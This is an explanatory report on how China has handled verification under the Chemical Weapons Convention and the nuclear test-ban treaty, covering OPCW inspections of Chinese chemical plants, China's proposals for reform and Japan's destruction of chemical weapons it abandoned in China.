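# China's record with intrusive verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

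## What the two treaties let inspectors and instruments do

China has joined two arms control regimes that rely on outsiders to check what happens on its territory, and it has treated them very differently. It had received 710 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) by March 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), it was among the last to connect its monitoring stations, which sent no data to Vienna until 2014 and stopped sending it in 2018 and 2019.

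Some of the difference comes from the treaties. They create different kinds of checks, and only one of them is in force.

### The chemical weapons ban

The CWC opened for signature in January 1993, took effect on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 member states. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own or have abandoned in another country.

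Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers today use it to make plastics. Finding phosgene in a factory therefore does not by itself prove a violation, and an inspector has to work out how much of it the factory makes and where it goes.

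Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state declares any chemical weapons, any former weapons plants and the parts of its civilian industry that handle relevant chemicals. It then updates the industrial declarations every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to check whether the declarations are true. The full treaty text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules. A fourth category covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals.

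| Category | Examples | A state must declare | The OPCW inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Production facilities, small laboratories aside | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent); thiodiglycol (a mustard gas ingredient) | Sites above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
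| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | Sites making more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites making more than 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Organic chemicals on no schedule | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Sites or plants above 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses outside weapons. A state may make small amounts for purposes such as research and protection, with a limit of one tonne at its main facility. Industry, by contrast, makes some Schedule 3 chemicals in very large quantities. The "other" plants are on the list because of what they might make, and inspectors visit them chiefly to confirm that nobody is producing a Schedule 1 chemical.

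Routine inspections are visits to sites that the host state has declared, and they do not require any suspicion. They cannot find a plant that a state has left off its list. For such cases, the treaty lets a member that suspects another request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of any place on the other's territory, declared or not.

China ratified the CWC on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect, so China has been bound by it from the first day. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the daily work of implementing the treaty, with provincial agencies under it.

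### The test ban

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, whether underground, underwater, in the air or in space. The ban covers explosions of any size, which makes it hard to check, because distant instruments may miss the smallest ones.

The CTBT's main verification tool is a worldwide network of 337 facilities: 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that analyse samples. The network combines four technologies. The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the full treaty text, sets the number of stations for each.

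The 170 seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground. Fifty are primary stations, which transmit continuously, and 120 are auxiliary stations, which supply data on request. Sixty infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear. Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect sound travelling through the ocean. The remaining 80 are radionuclide stations, which filter the air for radioactive particles. Half of them are also meant to detect radioactive noble gases, which can seep out of an underground test. The first three technologies can show that something exploded and roughly where, but only the radionuclide stations can show that the explosion was nuclear.

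The readings go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which belongs to the CTBTO, the body that builds and runs the network. Its analysts combine signals from many stations, calculate when and where each event happened, and mark the ones that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear events. The treaty leaves it to member states, not the analysts, to judge whether a state has tested a weapon.

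The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 22 of the network's stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and that analysts could place it within an area of 880 square kilometres. For the sixth test, in 2017, 189 stations contributed and the area shrank to 109 square kilometres. The later explosion was much larger, but the network had also grown. By the end of June 2025, 301 stations were in place, and the CTBTO had certified that 292 of them met its technical requirements.

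Governments can also use their own satellites and seismic sensors, which arms control treaties call national technical means. Evidence from the network, national technical means or both can support a request for an on-site inspection, the treaty's last resort. An inspection team would search the area of a suspicious event for up to 60 days, which could be extended by 70 days. The search area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, only slightly more than the area of uncertainty around the location of North Korea's first test.

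### A treaty still waiting to take effect

None of those inspections can happen yet. The CTBT takes effect only after 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the countries that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. As of August 2025, 35 of the 44 had ratified. China, the United States and Russia are among the nine that have not.

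China signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Only the United States signed earlier, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Thirty years later, China has not ratified the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not act to defeat its purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. However, signing does not bring the CTBT's detailed verification duties into effect.

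The monitoring stations run provisionally because the CTBT is not yet in force. The CTBTO is formally still a preparatory commission, which the signatories set up in November 1996 to get the system ready. The treaty obliges each member to supply data from its stations, but only once it is in force. Until then, a host that withholds data does not breach the CTBT. Many hosts sign a facility agreement with the CTBTO to settle practical matters such as customs clearance for equipment. China has 11 stations and one laboratory on the treaty's list, and the CTBTO's *Country Profiles* show its agreement as not yet concluded. Many other hosts lack one too. Only 50 of the 89 host states had signed one by July 2023, the date of the CTBTO's latest published count.

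On-site inspections have no provisional version. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out nuclear tests, which both deny. No government could ask the CTBTO to send a team to investigate.

### What makes a check intrusive

Both treaties require their organisations to work in the "least intrusive manner possible", but neither defines the phrase. One usable definition is that a check is more intrusive the less the host gets to decide. Intrusiveness then depends on who chooses the place, how much notice the host gets, whether the host can refuse or block the check, what outsiders may measure or take away, and who controls the data.

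The OPCW chooses where to carry out routine chemical inspections, but only from a list that the host wrote. It selects Schedule 3 sites and the "other" plants at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each plant. The treaty limits these visits to one country each year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in the two categories, or 20 if that is lower. A country reaches the limit of 20 at 340 sites, and further growth in its industry brings no additional visits of this kind. In a challenge inspection, the accusing state picks the place. Under the CTBT, the accusing state would also propose the search area. Negotiators wrote the locations of the CTBT's monitoring stations into the treaty in 1996, and a station cannot move without the host's agreement.

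Under the CWC, a host gets at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at Schedule 2 sites and 120 hours at Schedule 3 and "other" sites. For a challenge inspection, the minimum is 12 hours before the team reaches the country. The CTBT sets a notice period of 24 hours for an on-site inspection, but this understates the warning, because the host would hear of the request within six hours of its filing and the team would have up to six days to arrive. Underground nuclear debris would still be there after six days, though some of the surface evidence might not. Notice hardly matters for a monitoring station, since a working instrument records all the time.

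Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it, while an on-site inspection under the CTBT needs 30 votes in favour before it can begin. CWC members also have no right to refuse a routine inspection, but at Schedule 3 and "other" sites inspectors need the host's agreement to see records or enter other parts of the site.

Stations are the easiest to block in practice, whatever the law provides. The host owns and operates them, so it can stop the data by cutting a link. Doing so causes little embarrassment because outsiders cannot easily tell a deliberate cut from a fault, whereas turning inspectors back at the airport is a visible refusal. Certified primary seismic stations delivered on average about 88 per cent of their data in 2024, so gaps are normal.

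Inspectors' powers depend on the site. At a Schedule 2 plant they take samples to check for undeclared chemicals, see production records as appropriate, and stay for up to 96 hours. At Schedule 3 and "other" sites sampling is optional and the limit is 24 hours. Inspectors can send samples from those sites to an outside laboratory only if the host consents. A CTBT team would have to begin with its least intrusive methods, and drilling for evidence would require a separate vote in Vienna. Under managed access, which both treaties allow, a host may cover equipment or close off rooms to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

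The two treaties differ most in how they handle data. The OPCW has to keep what its inspectors learn confidential, so a chemical company can admit them without disclosing its business information to foreign competitors. Under the CTBT, every member has a right to all the data, raw and processed, from every station. The centre in Vienna already distributes data to signatories on a provisional basis, so analysts in Washington can get recordings from a seismic station in Lanzhou. The treaty does let a host country send its readings through a national data centre first, which means a government office handles the data before anyone abroad receives it.

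## Routine inspections of Chinese chemical plants

Most of the foreign inspections China has accepted under the two treaties were at chemical plants. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 OPCW inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). No other country has received as many. But China has the world's largest chemical industry, and the CWC limits how many of its plants the OPCW can visit in a year. At the pace of 2015 and 2016, most plants on China's list would receive a visit about once every 70 years.

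### From notice to final report

The procedural part of the CWC's Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, fixes much of an inspection's timetable to the hour. The OPCW could, for example, pick a plant in Jiangsu province that makes a flame retardant covered by Schedule 2.

China approves inspectors before it receives notice of an inspection. The OPCW sends every member the names and nationalities of its inspectors, and a government can reject any of them without giving a reason. Once notified of a particular inspection, the government can no longer remove anyone from that team. Approved inspectors hold multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, so a host cannot delay a visit by issuing visas slowly.

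The notice names the plant, the inspectors, the point of entry and the time of arrival. China must acknowledge it within an hour. China chooses its points of entry, but a team must be able to reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours. At the airport, officials may check the team's equipment and keep out anything that does not match the OPCW's approved list. Escorts then take the team to the plant.

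Plant staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on what the plant makes, how it is laid out and what safety rules apply. The tour can follow the chemicals through the plant, from the delivery area along the pipes to the reaction vessels, and on to storage and waste treatment. Inspectors choose what to look at, but for the reaction vessels the treaty mentions only the outside. They may not operate any equipment themselves. They check whether the plant could make what China has declared, in the declared amounts, and whether anything points to a Schedule 1 chemical.

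Inspectors also compare the plant's records with the declaration to check whether output matches and whether any of the chemical is missing. They can interview staff, but only with a Chinese representative present, who may object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team puts the question in writing. The host's staff, not the inspectors, take any photographs the team requests, and each side keeps a copy.

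Plant staff normally draw samples while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep duplicates. The inspectors can analyse samples on site with their own instruments. Any sample that leaves the site goes to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories.

The team presents its preliminary findings to the hosts within 24 hours of finishing. A Chinese official countersigns them only to acknowledge that China has seen them. The inspectors write their final report within 10 days, China may attach comments, and the OPCW's Director-General receives the report and any comments within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains unclear, the Director-General asks the government to explain, and must inform the Executive Council if the explanation doesn't resolve it.

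In March 2026 China's ambassador to the OPCW told the Council that industry inspections in China had left "zero outstanding issue" (Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). Outsiders cannot check this against the inspection reports, which are confidential.

Notice periods and time limits depend on the type of site. For Schedule 1 sites, the table uses the periods in the US regulations that implement the treaty (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

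| Type of site | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Most routine visits to one site in a year | Written agreement on procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 for a first visit) | Set in the agreement | No fixed number | Required |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before it reaches the plant | 96 hours | 2 | Required unless both sides waive it |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours | 2 | Only if the host asks |
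| Other chemical production | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours | 2 | Only if the host asks |

The manager of a Schedule 3 or "other" plant has five days to prepare for an inspection that lasts one day. Such an inspection is unlikely to catch prohibited activity under way, and is better suited to showing what the equipment could make and whether the plant is consistent with its declaration.

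### Counting the inspections

China's official annual reports on the treaty break the inspections down by type. The 2015 figures come from *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, and the 2016 figures come from *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter in the next edition.

| Inspections in China | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 plants | 7 | 8 |
| Schedule 3 plants | 11 | 7 |
| Other chemical production plants | 9 | 13 |
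| **All industrial inspections** | **27** | **28** |
| Chemical weapons abandoned by Japan | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **36** | **39** |

The running totals in the same reports rise from 429 to 467, an increase of 38 rather than 39, so the counts are slightly inconsistent. Of the 28 industrial visits in 2016, nine were in Jiangsu, five in Zhejiang and four in Shandong. The other ten were in seven provinces and cities, from Shanghai to Ningxia in the northwest.

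Inspectors took and analysed samples on site only once each year, both times at a Schedule 2 plant. Although the treaty calls for sampling at these plants, 13 of the 15 Schedule 2 inspections in China over those two years did not include it. In most cases inspectors relied on what they saw, the records and what staff told them.

The pace then dropped to an average of 15 industrial inspections a year, or 75 from 2018 to 2022, and the pandemic accounts for much of the fall. China received 15 in 2022, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), which leaves 60 for the previous four years. If 2018 and 2019 resembled 2016, nearly all of those 60 took place before the pandemic, and inspectors hardly visited Chinese industry in 2020 and 2021. Of the 15 inspections in 2022, 14 were at Schedule 2 plants and one was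 at a Schedule 1 facility, so none were at Schedule 3 or "other" plants.

China made some allowances to help the OPCW catch up. It opened five temporary points of entry, let teams in during public holidays, and allowed them to go straight from a Schedule 2 plant in one province to a plant in another. The ministry reported that inspections of every type had been back at their earlier level since the start of 2023.

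A widely available figure of 593 "industrial inspections" in China is almost certainly a mislabelled total for all kinds of inspection. It comes from *Build a community with shared security* (Tan, 2022), an April 2022 newspaper article by China's then ambassador to the OPCW. A running total cannot fall, but the State Council counted only 508 civilian industrial inspections more than two years later. In April 2023, the foreign ministry counted 621 inspections of all kinds, made up of 475 industrial inspections and 146 concerning abandoned Japanese weapons. A total of 593 a year earlier would mean 28 inspections took place in between, which is plausible, since China reported 15 industrial inspections in 2022 and about nine more in early 2023.

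The most recent Chinese figures are rounded. In July 2025 the same ambassador reported "more than 500" industry inspections (Tan (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation*), and in March 2026 Shen reported more than 540. If Shen counted in the same way as the State Council, China received at least 33 inspections in the little over 14 months between their counts, or about 28 a year, the same pace as in 2016. But the two counts may differ in scope, because "civilian industrial" inspections might leave out visits to China's military laboratory, which the foreign ministry's 475 includes.

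### How rarely inspectors visit most plants

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* caps visits to Schedule 3 and "other" plants at 20 a year per country, however many sites the country has. This keeps the number of inspections from growing faster.

China declared 1,425 industrial facilities in 2015, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*: 38 in Schedule 2, 176 in Schedule 3 and 1,211 in the "other" category. Combined inspections of Schedule 3 and "other" plants are limited each year to three plus 5 per cent of the number of such plants, or 20, whichever is lower. China had 1,387 of these plants, so the first figure was about 72 and the limit was 20. The OPCW reached that limit in both 2015 and 2016, visiting 11 Schedule 3 and nine "other" plants in the first year, and seven and 13 in the second.

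At 20 visits a year, inspecting all 1,387 sites once would take 69 years. If every site had the same chance of selection, a given plant would have about a one in seven chance of being inspected within ten years. The real odds vary because the OPCW weights its selection. Some listed sites are also too small to qualify for inspection, but excluding them would change the result only slightly, since 1,390 of the 1,450 sites China declared for 2022 were large enough to inspect.

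Without the ceiling of 20 visits a year, the formula would have allowed 72, enough to visit each site every 19 years on average. Small countries can face much closer scrutiny. A country with 40 such sites can receive up to five visits a year, enough to reach them all in eight years.

The ceiling does not cover Schedule 2 plants. At the 2015 rate of seven visits to 38 facilities, inspectors would reach each one about every five and a half years. These plants handle chemicals more closely related to weapons, and visits to them can last four times as long.

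China's lead in total inspections is less significant than it seems. Its plants made up about 28 per cent of the world's inspectable sites in 2022. The OPCW's budget provides for a return to 241 industry inspections worldwide in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. At 28 a year, China would receive about 12 per cent of them. India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC, counted 383 industry inspections in India by June 2024, not far below China's total.

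### How China prepares for inspectors

Seventeen government agencies share responsibility for the CWC in China and coordinate through a joint meeting. The industry ministry has an implementation office, and there are agencies under it in the provinces and in some cities and counties with large chemical industries. When an inspection team arrives, central and local officials receive it together with the plant's managers. The treaty lets them watch everything the inspectors do, provided they do not delay the work.

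The legal basis is a set of 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Companies need permits to build plants for controlled chemicals and to make, import or export them. The permits also help officials compile the list that China sends to The Hague, because companies must apply before they start production. Companies file their declarations online.

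Much of the work is classifying chemicals correctly. The "other" category covers a vast range of organic chemicals, and many companies do not know whether their products belong in it. In 2018 China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 of these chemicals, cross-checked it with the OPCW's staff and published it the following year. Such problems are common elsewhere too, and the errors that inspectors find most often in declarations worldwide include wrong entries for a plant's main activities, production capacity and product codes.

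In August 2016 the office also held a mock international inspection at a state-owned petrochemical plant in Urumqi, supervised by a senior ministry official (National Office for the Implementation of Chemical Weapons Convention's *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*). The stated aims were to test Xinjiang's ability to receive inspectors, to improve its management of controlled chemicals and to guard against safety risks. Inspectors did not visit Xinjiang that year. A rehearsal makes an inspection run smoothly and teaches staff what inspectors will ask and what they are entitled to see. Preparation is not suspicious in itself, since the British government also publishes guidance for companies that expect a visit.

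The value of routine inspections depends on whether China's list of declared plants is complete. The evidence on this is less reassuring, though it concerns exports rather than declarations. *China Chemical Overview*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes uneven enforcement of China's chemical export controls. Small and medium-sized companies caused problems, and local officials may have been unwilling to act against powerful state-owned ones. If the same weaknesses affect declarations, some plants are missing from the list.

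China's list also shrank from 1,855 sites in early 2008 to 1,450 for 2022. Closures and mergers could explain the change, but routine inspections cannot confirm this because inspectors go only to sites still on the list.

Trade data offer a partial check on China's declarations. Every member declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each country, so the OPCW can compare the exporter's figures with the importer's. The figures often disagree. China and many participants in OPCW discussions attribute this to differences in how governments compile the data rather than to concealment. That explanation is probably right in most cases, but frequent discrepancies make a false figure harder to spot.

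### What industry gets in return

An inspection takes time and attention from a plant's staff and brings the plant little direct benefit. The industry as a whole benefits more, through trade. The OPCW reimburses the host government for the inspection team's transport, lodging and interpreters.

Since April 2000, CWC members have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members. A member that sells Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member must obtain a certificate from the buyer's government stating what the chemicals are for and promising not to pass them on. With 193 members, the treaty covers almost the whole world market. If China had stayed out, its companies could not legally have traded Schedule 2 chemicals with any member.

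China has said that commercial use of these chemicals is growing in construction, textiles, pesticides and medicines. Exclusion from this trade would have been expensive for a country with the largest chemical industry, and 20 random visits a year plus a handful to Schedule 2 plants are a small burden by comparison. China's exporters therefore have an interest in keeping the inspections going, which is unusual for an arms control measure, though this does not prove that Beijing joined because of trade.

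### The old weapons plants and the military laboratory

Inspectors have also visited sites directly linked to chemical weapons. When China joined the CWC, it declared that it had once run a small offensive programme and had since dismantled it. According to NTI, China listed small-scale facilities for making chemical warfare agents and has since verifiably destroyed them.

At a declared chemical weapons production facility, CWC inspectors check the declaration against what is on the site, confirm that production has stopped, and verify that the facility is destroyed. This goes much further than an inspection of an ordinary chemical plant, which does not have to be destroyed. Inspectors could establish what happened to the facilities China had declared, but not whether the list was complete, which American officials doubted for years.

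China also has a laboratory that legally makes Schedule 1 chemicals for work on protection against chemical attack. It belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences. The treaty allows each country one such laboratory, called a "single small-scale facility". Besides limiting each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, the treaty restricts the laboratory's equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production line may not run continuously. These rules make it difficult to turn the laboratory into a factory quickly, and inspectors can check the volume limits by measuring the vessels.

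The institute has a second laboratory, which may make up to 10 kilograms a year. China tells the OPCW in advance what it plans to produce at both laboratories, and afterwards reports what it made, how, from which ingredients, and how much it used and stored. At the main laboratory, inspectors check that the declared quantities are correct and the total stays below the limit. At the smaller one, they also check that the amounts suit the stated purpose and that nobody has made an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical or diverted a declared one. The treaty allows on-site monitoring instruments as well as visits.

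The breakdowns for 2015 and 2016 list no visit to either laboratory. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported an OPCW "technical visit" to the main laboratory in June 2019 and a Schedule 1 inspection in 2022. The institute also houses one of two Chinese laboratories that the OPCW has approved to analyse samples.

China has therefore routinely accepted foreign inspectors inside a military research institute, but under narrow conditions. China declared the laboratories itself, a written agreement sets the procedures, and the inspectors check the quantities and uses of particular chemicals. They have no general right to look into the institute's other research.

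### What China wants to change

In a position paper on industry verification issued before the OPCW's May 2023 review conference, China (2023) asked for fewer visits to some Schedule 2 plants, a wider spread of inspections among countries and less discretion for inspectors.

The Schedule 2 request concerns a group of phosphorus compounds numbered 2B04 in the OPCW's *Schedules of Chemicals*. They contain a phosphorus-carbon bond, as do nerve agents such as sarin, and some are ingredients for those agents. They are also useful as flame retardants, and demand has grown as manufacturers have moved away from older retardants that contain chlorine or bromine. Plants that handle 2B04 chemicals now make up 60 to 70 per cent of declared Schedule 2 facilities, and the OPCW has a backlog of Schedule 2 inspections. China proposed that the OPCW reassess the risk of these plants and reinspect them less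 often. It also questioned whether some of these chemicals still fit the definition of Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.

The request about geography concerns the "other" plants. The OPCW gives priority to sites it has never visited. As smaller countries run out of these, the selection will concentrate on countries that still have many. The OPCW's staff expected the number of countries with unvisited sites to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which they called a "tipping point". China proposed treating a site as unvisited again after a certain number of years, which would bring the smaller countries back into the selection. It cited a 2011 Executive Council guideline that no country should go more than about eight years between industry inspections.

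The tipping point is less of a threat to China than this suggests. China had already reached the ceiling of 20 in 2015 and 2016, so the change cannot bring it more random visits than it received then, and a wider spread could bring it fewer.

China wanted less "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion" in how the OPCW evaluates inspection results. It also asked that member governments approve any temporary measures by the OPCW's staff, and that sampling focus on the riskier Schedule 2 plants because the equipment is expensive to transport.

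Most of this looks like ordinary cost-cutting by a country that hosts many inspections and, by Tan's account, pays over 20 per cent of the OPCW's budget. Companies everywhere want clear criteria and fewer interruptions. Several of the proposals would also improve the system. For example, China suggested concentrating repeat visits to "other" plants on those where inspectors had found uncertainties or where output had changed sharply, which a government trying to weaken the inspections would have little reason to propose.

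Together, though, the changes would reduce scrutiny in China where it is now most frequent. Among industrial inspections, only those at Schedule 2 plants can increase as China's chemical industry grows, and 2B04 plants probably account for many of them. Tighter criteria would make inspectors' conclusions more consistent but make it harder to record a suspicion that fits no category. Britain has pressed for more inspections rather than fewer at any type of plant, and in March 2026 it again supported restoring the yearly total to 241 (UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026)).

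The case for fewer visits to 2B04 plants is weaker than the rest of the paper. China bases it on how widely industry now uses the chemicals. Under the treaty, the criteria for how often to inspect a plant again include the toxicity of its chemicals, the quantities it stores, its production capacity and how easily it could be converted to make weapons. The OPCW may also consider commercial use, because the list is not exhaustive. But a larger market for flame retardants means more plants with bigger stocks of a nerve agent ingredient, which increases the risk under the listed criteria.

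China's *Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), a paper for the annual conference of members that November, again called for reform of industry inspections but did not repeat the detailed proposals of 2023.

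## Japanese chemical weapons abandoned in China

China wants more OPCW inspection of the places where the Japanese army left chemical weapons in 1945, although it wants fewer visits to some of its own chemical plants. *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2025) asks the OPCW to "reinforce its monitoring and verification efforts" at the abandoned weapons sites, and Shen made a similar appeal in March 2026. Although these sites are in China, the inspectors are checking on Japan, which has to destroy the weapons and pay for the work.

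### What the treaty requires

The CWC's rules on abandoned weapons cover chemical weapons that one country left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the host's consent. The country that left them must destroy them and supply all the money, technology, experts and facilities. The host must provide "appropriate cooperation", which the treaty does not define. *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Deng and Evans, 1997) pointed out that Japan and China therefore had to negotiate the technology, the plant sites and the timetable.

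Both governments declare what they know about the weapons, and the OPCW inspects the sites to check those declarations. If it is unclear who left the weapons, the OPCW can collect evidence. It also verifies their destruction, which was originally due by April 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect, with a possible extension of five years.

### From burial to the treaty clause

Japan began using chemical weapons in China in 1937. Deng and Evans cite estimates of 80,000 casualties and 10,000 deaths, while China's government counts more than 200,000 casualties. In August 1945 Japanese units hid their remaining stocks because Tokyo feared the advancing Soviet army would find proof that Japan had violated the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using such weapons. One unit threw drums of chemical agent off a railway bridge into the Nen River. Another buried more than 200 drums in two pits.

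People have been finding the weapons by accident ever since. In 2003 construction workers in the northeastern city of Qiqihar dug up five barrels of mustard gas and sold them as scrap. The gas put 44 people in hospital and killed one of them, according to Sixth Tone's *Ghosts from the Shells*. China says the weapons have caused more than 2,000 casualties since the war.

Chinese authorities moved many of the weapons after the war. Between 1951 and 1963, a committee in Dunhua county, Jilin province, oversaw construction of two pits to bury munitions found in other parts of the country. These are almost certainly the two pits at Haerbaling, now the largest site.

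In 1990, China asked Japan to deal with the weapons, according to *Development of the ACW projects* by Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan first replied that there was too little evidence of who had owned them, and that it had sent only incapacitating agents, such as tear gas, to China. Joint surveys that began in 1991 led Japan to change its position on both points.

China also raised the matter in the CWC negotiations in Geneva. In February 1992 its delegate reported that about 2 million abandoned munitions still awaited destruction (Hu (1992), in *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting*). He referred to Japan only as "a foreign State". He proposed a clause obliging every member to destroy the chemical weapons it had abandoned on another state's territory, and the final treaty includes it in almost the same words. The figure of 2 million now looks far too high, since Japan had recovered only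 about 183,000 items across China by March 2026.

The clause mattered a great deal to Beijing. In June 2026, the chair of a Japanese government advisory panel recalled that China had refused to join the CWC unless the weapons at Haerbaling were dealt with (panel minutes, Cabinet Office of Japan, *第２６回遺棄化学兵器処理事業に関する有識者会議*, 2026).

In a memorandum signed with China on 30 July 1999, Japan accepted responsibility for the weapons already confirmed as its own and any confirmed later. China agreed to let Japan destroy them on Chinese territory, which China describes as a major concession. In return, Japan must obey Chinese law and, in principle, meet Chinese environmental standards, according to the Japanese summary in FAS's *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999). The two governments choose the technology and the sites together. They signed a second memorandum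 in 2012, the year the extended deadline ran out.

### Recovery and destruction

Japan began recovering the weapons in 2000 and destroying them in 2010. It uses mobile units for smaller stocks and a permanent complex at Haerbaling, where equipment either detonates the shells in a controlled way or heats them until they explode. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *遺棄化学兵器処理事業の進捗状況について* (2026) gives totals for each site up to March 2026.

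| Place | Period | Items destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | 2010–2012 | 35,681 |
| Shijiazhuang | 2012–2016 | 2,567 |
| Wuhan | 2014–2015, 2024–2025 | 3,983 |
| Harbin | 2019–2024 | 7,379 |
| Haerbaling | Since 2014 | 99,768 |
| **Total** | | **149,378** |

More than half of this total was destroyed in the last three years. A large new plant opened at Haerbaling in October 2022, and the number of items destroyed rose from about 5,900 in the year to March 2023 to more than 30,000 in each of the last two years. By March 2026 Japan had recovered 183,241 items, of which 33,863 were in storage awaiting destruction.

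Nobody knows how many munitions remain in the ground. The declaration to the OPCW gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 for Haerbaling, but Japan now estimates that the site originally held 100,000 to 200,000. Japan had dug up 100,163 of these by March 2026.

### Four missed deadlines and a fifth in 2027

Japan missed the deadlines of 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022. Each time China agreed to a new date and the OPCW's Executive Council approved it. The OPCW's current plan, *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), requires Japan to finish destruction at Haerbaling by the end of 2027, along with everything in storage elsewhere that Japan had declared by the end of 2022.

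Japan intends to stop digging at Haerbaling in September 2027 and to destroy the last shells there by the end of November. At its recent pace, it could destroy roughly 50,000 more by then, enough for the 16,056 Haerbaling shells now in storage and about 34,000 still in the ground. That would bring the total destroyed from the site to around 134,000. If the pits held many more than that, Japan will be late again unless it speeds up.

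Other parts of the plan are already behind schedule. Japan could not obtain land for a destruction site in Xinzhou, where it was due to finish in 2025, and now expects to do the work in Taiyuan in 2027. In Liaoyuan, two underground tanks hold 74 tonnes of chemical agent mixed with lime. Destruction there was due to start in early 2026, but Japan does not expect to begin full-scale removal before 2027. Excavation also continues at three sites where Japan had promised to make its best efforts to finish by the end of 2025.

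Meeting the 2027 deadline would not end the work, because the plan sets no final date for several other burial sites or for weapons that are found later.

### Two explanations for the delays

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023) attributes all four missed deadlines to Japan's "insufficient attention and inputs", and says that Japan has not dealt with contaminated soil. Shen told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the root causes also included Japan's "improper historical attitude". In November 2026 China held an event on the subject at the OPCW's annual conference, where it warned of a fifth missed deadline and said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent that year, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

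Japan's public statements at the OPCW mostly report progress. In *Statement*, Nakano (2025) told members that Japan had "consistently dedicated substantial resources" to destroying the weapons. Officials and advisers were more candid at the June 2026 panel meeting, where they said the shells are so corroded that workers at Haerbaling have to dig them out by hand, one at a time. A leaking shell had injured people there the previous month, probably because traces of agent too small for the detectors got onto their skin as protective clothing came off. One panel member attributed some delays to circumstances on the Chinese side.

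The rise in output after 2022 supports China's complaint, since it suggests that Japan could have gone faster if it had built a large plant earlier. However, the pandemic stopped all recovery and destruction for a year from April 2020. China's claim of falling investment is also hard to reconcile with Japan's accounts, which show record spending of 58.1 billion yen in the year to March 2026, up from 49.3 billion the year before. China's figure may refer to new budget allocations, which can fall while spending rises.

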